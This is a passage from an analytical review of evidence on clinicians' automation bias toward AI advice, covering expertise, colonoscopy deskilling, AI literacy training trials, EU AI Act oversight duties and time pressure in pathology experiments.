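The autism experiment appears to show an even sharper contrast, but it is based on very few decisions. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four children's records, two of them with ADIS, which uses a language model called BioBERT to label behaviours and suggest a diagnosis. When ADIS was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and qualified clinicians 66.7%. When it was right, trainees made the right decision 68.8% of the time and qualified clinicians 56.3%. The interaction between training and the tool's correctness was statistically significant.

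The 0% is none out of four decisions and the 66.7% is four out of six, and all ten concerned just two children. In one child's record, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism, which contradicted ADIS. Three of the four trainees without ADIS judged this child correctly, but neither of the two trainees who used it did. This is consistent with over-reliance, but six decisions are too few to establish it. Qualified clinicians scored only nine out of 16 when ADIS was right, which is equally weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that experts can be too sceptical.

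According to the autism paper, a wound care study by Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that certified training and physician-level experience reduced agreement with incorrect AI recommendations but did not eliminate it. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a study of recognizing moisture-damaged skin, lists low self-confidence and short work experience among the characteristics that make people more likely to accept false advice, but notes that people with these characteristics may also benefit most from AI. Keeping the software from junior staff would therefore protect them from its errors, but could also deprive them of help they need more than others do.

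The pattern is much less clear in the larger set of studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Eleven studies examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. Experts agreed with the AI less often than novices in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship. In studies of performance, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two.

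Studies disagree partly because they define experts differently. An expert might be a specialist in one study and anyone past residency in another. More importantly, experts may agree with AI less often because they accept less advice of any kind, right or wrong. In four of five studies of attitudes, they trusted AI less or found it less helpful. Only two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. These results, like those from mammography and aneurysm detection, suggest that experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but the body of evidence is small.

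These experiments show who resists wrong advice better, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from practice, because researchers can't randomly assign years of experience. Senior clinicians also differ from juniors in other ways, such as their age and how used they are to contradicting others. Some doctors who found the work difficult will also have left the specialty.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

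If clinical skill protects against wrong advice, software that weakened this skill would gradually make its own errors harder to catch. Evidence on whether software weakens skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

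Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The same 19 doctors, who averaged 27.6 years of experience, worked in both periods. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

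*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with GI Genius, a similar system sold by Medtronic. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
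|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that inexperienced doctors detected more growths with AI. Neither group differed significantly from its baseline after the AI was removed.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a 25.3% detection rate with AI, which makes the Polish result less alarming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, but in Poland detection with AI was lower than it had been before the centres had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers detection, though more of them were men,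 which raises it. The decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases, and no comparison group worked without AI over the same months.

Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author and an author of the Norwegian one, suggested another explanation to The ASCO Post. Regular use of AI may have made doctors perform worse without it. If so, the earlier trials compared AI with an artificially weak alternative and overstated its benefit. This is possible, but it seems unlikely that doctors with nearly three decades of experience lost their ability in about three months. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may just have searched less carefully on days when the software was off.

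The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a decline either. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection after AI compared with before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, a detection rate of 28% would fall to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the normal improvement of trainees over time could hide some loss of skill. The study's 5 mm threshold may also have hidden a decline, because it would partly miss smaller growths. Any loss in Poland may have involved such growths, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change there.

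Learning with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later achieved better quality measures in independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so the difference may be due to individual talent.

All of these studies test doctors working without AI, so they measure unaided skill and cannot measure over-reliance on the software's advice. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths is less likely to notice one that the software misses, but even a doctor whose unaided skill is unchanged may search less carefully while the software is running. To find out whether long use increases over-reliance, researchers would have to test the same doctors on the software's mistakes before they start using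 it and again months later.

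## Training clinicians to use AI

AI training is a popular proposal for reducing over-reliance, partly because it is much quicker than gaining clinical experience. *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, an opinion paper from 2024, suggests that clinicians without AI education are more prone to automation bias. But "AI training" can mean at least four kinds of teaching, and each would affect a different part of the decision to check AI advice.

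### Four kinds of teaching

General AI literacy training covers how AI systems learn from data, why they make mistakes and how to judge their output. A doctor who thinks a language model looks up its answers in a database would learn that it predicts text and can invent a source. In the checking rule, q × d × L > c, this training mostly changes q, the clinician's estimate of the chance of an error. But a general course raises q for all advice alike, so clinicians may become more suspicious without getting better at telling which advice is wrong.

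Training on one tool's known failures lets the clinician use a different error rate, q, for different patients. Suppose a mammography system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 32 of them occur among the 100 patients with breast implants. The error rate is then 32% with implants and 2% without. If d is still 0.6, L is 100 and c is 2, a radiologist who knows only the overall rate of 5% should check all 1,000 cases, and will catch 30 errors. One who knows the separate rates should check only the 100 patients with implants, and will catch about 19 errors, nearly two-thirds as many, with a tenth of the checks. However, this training requires the vendor to know and disclose where the tool fails, and a software update can make it obsolete.

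Clinicians can practice on cases in which an instructor has planted errors in some of the AI's advice, and then find out which advice was wrong. This should mainly raise d, because people who have seen a plausible wrong answer are more likely to recognize the next one. It may also build a habit of checking. Remembering an error they missed might help clinicians who skip checks because they don't think to check, whereas a lecture on error rates won't help them much.

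Feedback on their own reliance shows clinicians how often they gave up right answers and how often they rejected useful corrections. It is the only one of the four that could show clinicians they rely on the software too little. The dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested ignored nine out of ten useful corrections, so a lecture warning them about automation bias would have addressed the wrong problem.

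### Wrong advice for physicians with 20 hours of training

The best-known trial concerns general AI literacy. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write effective instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

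Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as well as their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive a set with errors planted in three of the six. According to the study's registry record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

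The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's pre-registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a task in which physicians named three possible diagnoses for each patient, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so most of the score depended on the rest of the physician's reasoning. The graders did not know which advice a physician had received.

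| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant. They also understate the effect of wrong advice, because the averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three would have been about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT.

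The 28-point gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. It doesn't measure how many right answers physicians gave up, because they didn't first answer alone and no group worked without AI. The loss of help could be large. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If the cases in the two trials were about equally difficult, the physicians who received planted errors may still have done better than they would have without AI, even on the flawed cases. The comparison is loose because the trials tested different physicians, but it shows how useful a group working without AI would have been.

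The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by subtle errors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more, or even fewer if the course made people more comfortable with the model.

### The comparison with a mistaken colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information from a colleague has similar effects. If so, the physicians' scores fell because people are influenced by advice, and it mattered little that this advice came from a machine.

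Nothing in the trial contradicts this, since no group received the same errors from a human, and an earlier experiment provides some evidence for it. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human. Human experts had written all the advice, so the experiment tested the effect of the label, not of a language model's fluent prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent and assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

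The reply is a fair objection to treating the result as a weakness specific to how doctors respond to machines, but it is less reassuring about patient safety. A doctor asks a colleague about a few difficult patients, whereas software can advise on every patient, and a flaw in one widely used model affects thousands of doctors at once. Colleagues also vary, so a doctor learns whose opinion on a rash to trust, and a colleague who is guessing will often say so.

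If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, clinicians would benefit more from learning how to weigh advice of any kind than from a course on how language models work. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, describes how two equally experienced physicians who disagree are trained to explain their reasoning to each other, which can expose errors on either side. When a physician disagrees with an algorithm, it is unclear how much weight to give the algorithm's suggestion. The review reports a proposal to train physicians to handle such disagreements, which seems closer to what the physicians in Pakistan needed than more hours on writing prompts.

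### Comparing trained with untrained clinicians

To test whether AI literacy training reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to train some clinicians, leave others untrained and give both groups wrong advice. Most of the evidence so far lacks at least one of these elements, and the reviews by Goddard and by Jackson and colleagues found only a few studies on training or knowledge of AI.

In the earlier trial in Pakistan, all 58 physicians had received AI training before the researchers randomly gave some of them access to a language model. The adjusted gain from access was 27.5 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that this result underscores a critical need for AI education. But the trial varied only access to the model, so the gain can't be credited to training.

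Comparing this result with Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) gives only weak evidence about the effect of training. In that trial of physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Physicians who scored 74% without AI had much less to gain from it than physicians who scored 42.6%. Some have proposed that poor prompting explains the small gain, which would make a course in prompting valuable, but the trial did not test that explanation.

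Even if training helps clinicians get better answers from a model, it may not reduce over-reliance. They could be just as likely to accept the remaining errors, or more likely, because the tool is better and they helped produce its answers.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried training second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case on a website with a built-in AI chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same.

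Students who got worse and students who improved both rated the chatbot as more influential than students who didn't change did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. A student whose ranking changed for the worse is correct to call the chatbot influential. Testing whether students could tell good influence from bad would require asking them whether they thought the chatbot had improved their answer.

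The more worrying result is that 26 students, 14% of the class, became less accurate, although some would probably have changed their rankings on a second look even without a chatbot. There was also no group without the lecture. The exercise is a reasonable teaching method, and the paper recommends following it with a teacher-led discussion, which would let students find out whether the chatbot had helped or misled them.

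A trial that isolates the effect of training would be expensive. Suppose untrained physicians accept 40% of wrong recommendations and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of decisions on wrong advice needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

If each physician saw three wrong recommendations, as in Qazi's trial, the study would need 118 physicians in each group, or 236 in total. The real number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to be similar, so three of them provide less information than three decisions by different people. Half of the physicians would also need 20 hours of teaching. The researchers could recruit fewer physicians by showing each one more wrong recommendations, but participants would soon notice that the tool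 was unreliable.

Such a trial would need correct advice too, to show whether the course had merely made physicians suspicious of everything.

### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Clinicians see what happens to their patients, so they might learn a tool's weaknesses by using it and not need a course. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn this way in two online experiments with 223 physicians, under conditions that made learning much easier than it is in a hospital.

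The physicians treated 60 fictional patients for a fictional disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were made up and had no predictive value, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

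In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both groups was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
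| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, this would have harmed patients. An average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group than in the other group. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group recovered.

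Physicians rated the useless drug well above zero even for patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates, so the labels alone can't explain their belief that it worked. Vinas and colleagues attribute this belief to a causal illusion, in which people who often give a treatment and often see recoveries credit the treatment for the recoveries. The ratings for the high-sensitivity patients fit this explanation. They were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered, as if the physicians had paid little attention to what happened to patients they left untreated. The labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups.

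Following the labels also left physicians with little evidence of how patients do without the drug. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients, and the three left untreated were far too few for a comparison. Real clinicians face the same difficulty whenever they act on a prediction, because they never see what would have happened otherwise. If a doctor admits every patient the software calls high-risk and they all do well, the software may have been right, or the patients may never have been in danger.

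These physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI system had been tested, so it made sense for them to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues accept that the behaviour could reflect appropriate deference rather than a failure to learn, and note that doctors generally learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Each physician also saw only modest evidence against the labels. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates could easily differ by ten points by chance. But chance would favour the low-sensitivity group about as often as the high-sensitivity group, so it can't explain why the average ratings of more than a hundred physicians twice differed in the direction of the labels.

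In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how closely they followed the labels. This is a small problem for courses that aim to make clinicians more sceptical, since a change in attitude may not change what they do. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians trained in clinical research might do better because they are used to testing hypotheses. Their experiments didn't examine this, but the suggestion is sensible because comparing treated with untreated patients in one's own practice is a research skill.

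### Practising with errors and getting feedback

Experience alone taught these physicians little, so training would have to include planned practice with failures. The classic experiment on such practice comes from outside medicine. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while others only learned that failures could occur. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. People who checked less were more likely to act on a wrong diagnosis.

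This is better evidence for practice than anything on general AI literacy, because the experiment compared two kinds of preparation and recorded checking directly. It also suggests that experiencing failures affects people differently from being told about them. But the sample was only 24 people, none of them clinicians, and the aid was much simpler than GPT-4o. The experiment also provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts. A clinician who practises with errors in half of the cases and then uses a tool that is wrong 1% of the time will learn from daily work that the tool can usually be trusted.

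*Do as AI say* proposes something similar for medicine, where clinicians would review a library of selected cases showing a new tool's strengths and weaknesses before using it. This combines practice with instruction on one tool's failures, and including the strengths should keep clinicians from learning to reject everything. The paper calls the design of such training an open question. A good library would need cases where clinicians can see the error if they look, because a mistake that nobody could have detected teaches them only that the tool is sometimes wrong.

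To give clinicians feedback on their reliance on AI, a hospital needs to know what they thought before they saw its advice. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a report for the National Health Service, describes a system in which the clinician records a first judgement, sees the AI's prediction, then records a final decision. People interviewed for the report suggested this mainly to make clinicians think before they see the advice, but it would also give them continuous feedback. The hospital could calculate RAIR and RSR from these records once it added the correct answer for each case.

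Doctors would learn only slowly from ordinary work how readily they defer to wrong AI recommendations. Suppose a doctor sees 20 recommendations a day for 220 days a year, or 4,400 in total, and 2% are wrong. If the doctor's own first answer is right in 80% of those 88 cases, there are about 70 chances a year to give up a right answer. If the hospital learns the true diagnosis in only one case out of ten, the doctor gets feedback on about seven of them. A doctor who wrongly switched in two of those seven would learn almost nothing about their own tendency to defer. Training cases with planted AI errors are more efficient, because the instructor knows the answers and can include as many errors as the lesson requires.

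Recording a first judgement also takes time, and the report warns that it should not burden the clinician. It adds that showing the AI's prediction late can make people more likely to reject it inappropriately. That would make things worse for clinicians like Küper's dermatologists, who already ignored most useful corrections.

Software can also give clinicians some of this guidance while they are making a decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by Qazi's group, tested warning cues of this kind.

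### How much clinicians know about AI

Surveys tend to measure what clinicians know about AI rather than what training they have received. *Knowledge, attitude, and practice of artificial intelligence among doctors and medical students*, a 2022 survey of 470 people in Pakistan, found that about seven in ten understood the basics of AI, but only about a third were familiar with machine learning and deep learning. Almost 77% were unaware of AI's practical uses in medicine. These figures are dated because AI has changed so much, and the share unaware of its medical uses would surely be lower today. Still, they suggest that the physicians in Qazi's trial, who had 20 hours of instruction, were far better prepared than their colleagues.

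The people interviewed for Health Education England's report thought clinicians needed a basic understanding of cognitive biases, both with and without AI, and that current clinical training didn't provide it. This gap is more relevant than a lack of technical knowledge, because knowing what deep learning is would not help anyone notice a missing drug interaction.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made some training a legal duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places obligations on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them in their work, such as hospitals that use diagnostic software. Three of the Act's duties are relevant to over-reliance. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed one of them and delayed the other two.

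| Duty | Who has it | Applies to AI in medical devices from |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers | 2 August 2028 |
| Assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

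The literacy duty covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. It used to require organisations to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, organisations now have to take measures to support its development, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The measures should still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system and the people on whom they use it.

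The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change by saying that strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. That argument is stronger for a shop that uses a chatbot than for a hospital. Under the new wording, a hospital could probably comply by offering a general online course, even if its doctors learned nothing about how their own diagnostic software fails. On 2 August 2026, national authorities gained the power to enforce the duty, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority.

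The other two duties are more specific but apply only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among the products whose high-risk rules start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline confirms that the rules start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, such as those used in recruitment. Systems on the market before their start date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. Some hospitals could therefore keep using older diagnostic software for years without either duty applying.

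Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. The first requirement corresponds to instruction on one tool's known failures. It makes sense to make the provider responsible for this, because the provider has the test results.

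The evidence that awareness protects anyone is much weaker. The students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong and still usually prescribed the dangerous drug when the software failed to warn them. Qazi's physicians had learned to evaluate a model's output critically. A provider could comply with the AI Act by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the user manual, but this seems unlikely to change what a busy doctor does. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

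Article 26 covers part of that gap because it applies to the hospital, which controls who does the checking. The Omnibus left its wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The article requires that the people in charge of oversight have competence, training, authority and the necessary support. A junior doctor who spots an error but doesn't dare to overrule the software lacks authority, which an AI course can't provide.

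The European Commission could limit the awareness duty for medical devices. The amended Act allows it to limit certain requirements for AI in regulated products where the law on those products already gives equivalent or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals will have to find competent, trained people to oversee high-risk devices whatever the Commission decides.

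## Time pressure

A clinician who knows how a tool fails and has the authority to overrule it still needs time to check its advice. The FDA's guidance presents it as established that urgency increases automation bias. Few clinical experiments have varied the time available. In the most direct one, pathologists under time pressure gave the AI's advice more weight but did not abandon correct answers for its incorrect ones more often.

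### How a deadline could act

Suppose a pathologist is estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image and the software suggests 70%. With enough time, the pathologist would look closely at several areas and settle on 40%.

A deadline may cut short a clinician's check of the advice, and disagreeing with advice tends to take longer than agreeing with it. When Wysocki and colleagues tested the hospital admission tool CORONET, health professionals took a median of 48 seconds per case when they agreed with its score and 61 seconds when they didn't. When the tool also gave an explanation, the times were 38 and 84 seconds, a statistically significant difference. A limit of one minute per case would have interrupted mainly the people who disagreed. The difference may be partly because people disagree more often on difficult cases, which take longer anyway.

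The pathologist's own estimate may also get worse, which is a good reason to rely more on the software. If the two estimates are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (advice error)²]

where each error is the typical distance from the truth. If both are usually off by 10 percentage points, the best weight is 0.5. If hurrying raises the pathologist's error to 15 points, it becomes 225/325, or 0.69. Heavier reliance under a deadline can therefore be sensible, although the pathologist will also move further when the advice is wrong.

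Anchoring is harder to justify. People who start from a given figure and adjust it tend to stop too early, and they stop even earlier when they have less time. A pathologist who starts at 70% and works down may have reached only 55% when time runs out.

But a deadline could also reduce reliance on the software. Reading the advice and comparing it with the image takes time, so a pathologist who has already settled on 40% might save time by ignoring the advice and anchoring on their own answer.

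### Ten seconds per image

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing, as the true percentage.

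The AI was a real cell-detection model that the researchers had trained on one of the three public image collections they used. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. Participants saw its percentage, coloured dots on the cells it had detected, and an example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers calculated that entering an estimate takes at least seven seconds, but pilot testers found that too short, so they set the limit at the fastest tester's average time per image. When three-quarters of the time had passed, the software blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended, so the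 countdown mainly limited viewing time.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Rosbach and colleagues predicted that time pressure would increase both the frequency of automation bias (the number of negative consultations) and its severity (how far off the resulting estimates were). They concluded that it increased only the severity.

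The identical counts don't show that the countdown had no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from four fewer negative consultations per 100 estimates to four more, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without this being detected. A negative consultation was also possible only when a pathologist's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the 280 estimates fit that description, so RSR can't be calculated. If the countdown made fewer first answers correct, the 19 negative consultations would be a larger share of those cases.

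The evidence on severity is weaker still. Each average comes from only 19 estimates, and individual errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. If we treat the estimates as independent, the confidence interval for the 8.4-point increase runs from about −4 to 21. The researchers ran no significance test on these cases because the cases were so few and didn't fit the usual statistical assumptions. They describe the averages and say that severity "appeared" to increase, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

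A larger error also doesn't always have worse consequences. If a sample contains 15% tumour cells, an estimate of either 45% or 55% would lead to a sequencing test the sample isn't suitable for. The difference would matter only for a test with a threshold between those two figures.

Average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase. But unlike weight of advice, this measure ignores whether people move toward the AI's estimate or away from it. A pathologist who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI suggests 70% has a weight of advice of −0.25 but a reliance score of 0.17. Hurried estimates are probably more scattered, which would raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI.

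If the pathologists did rely more on the AI under the countdown, they may have been right to. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried pathologist's, then the best weight for its advice rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when the countdown raises the pathologist's error to 15.3 points. That is almost exactly the change in the experiment. The match is partly luck, because the figure for the AI's error is a guess, but reliance could increase this much without any failure of vigilance.

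The countdown added 1.7 points to the average error without AI, but only 0.5 points with it. Hurried pathologists with AI were more accurate than unhurried pathologists without it. An understaffed laboratory might reasonably accept some over-reliance on AI in exchange for this accuracy.

However, the experiment doesn't firmly establish that AI offset the loss. The loss without AI was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), and the difference between the losses with and without AI was far from significant (p = 0.46). The round with AI always came second, so some of the improvement may come from having already seen the images.

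### Two more analyses of the same estimates

Rosbach and colleagues (2026) used the same data to study anchoring. They fitted separate regressions for estimates made with and without the countdown, predicting each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure. Without the countdown, the first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's figure 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The researchers conclude that time pressure strengthened anchoring on the AI, but they didn't test whether the difference in weights could be due to chance.

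Unlike the reliance score, the regression accounts for direction, but it can attribute a change to the AI's advice when the pathologist only looked at the image again. A pathologist who ignored the AI and judged the image a second time would tend to give an estimate near the true value, and therefore near the AI's figure whenever the AI was right. If the countdown made first estimates less reliable, they would also predict the final ones less well, and the AI's figure would get more weight in the regression even if the advice had no more influence. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how large this effect is.

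The same problem affects another of the paper's results. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The difference may mean that the pathologists could tell good advice from bad, or just that a second look brought them closer to the truth.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Rosbach and colleagues looked at final estimates that were off by more than five points, in cases where the pathologist and the AI had erred in the same direction. Pathologists stayed closer to the AI's figure when it was close to their own first estimate. For every 10 extra points between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was 6.5 points further from the AI's figure without the countdown and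 5.6 points further with it. The researchers take the smaller number as a sign that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias took over.

A simpler explanation is that the pathologists relied more on the AI whether or not it agreed with them. Always moving 35% of the way towards the advice leaves 65% of the original gap, and always moving 44% leaves 56%, so a general increase in reliance would produce the fall from 6.5 to 5.6. The researchers recognize that a constant weight could create such a pattern, so they ran a second analysis. In it, the pathologists gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.60 when it was close to their first estimate and 0.43 when it was far from it. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, but the researchers didn't repeat the analysis with and without the countdown.

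All three papers report more reliance under time pressure, but they describe the same 28 people and the same 560 estimates made with AI, so their agreement shouldn't count as replication.

### Experiments outside medicine

Research in other fields has produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less.

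Relying more on a decision aid can improve performance when the aid is highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore such an aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants screened X-rays of luggage, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability, and with more or less time to inspect each image. Time pressure didn't improve performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself. The paper concludes that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes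 after the person's own assessment.

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement may explain much of the disagreement between experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments on people without relevant expertise. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI prediction at the start of each task, and those with less time adjusted less when the prediction was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after participants had given a first answer, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. In both experiments, a shortage of time seems to have made people stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

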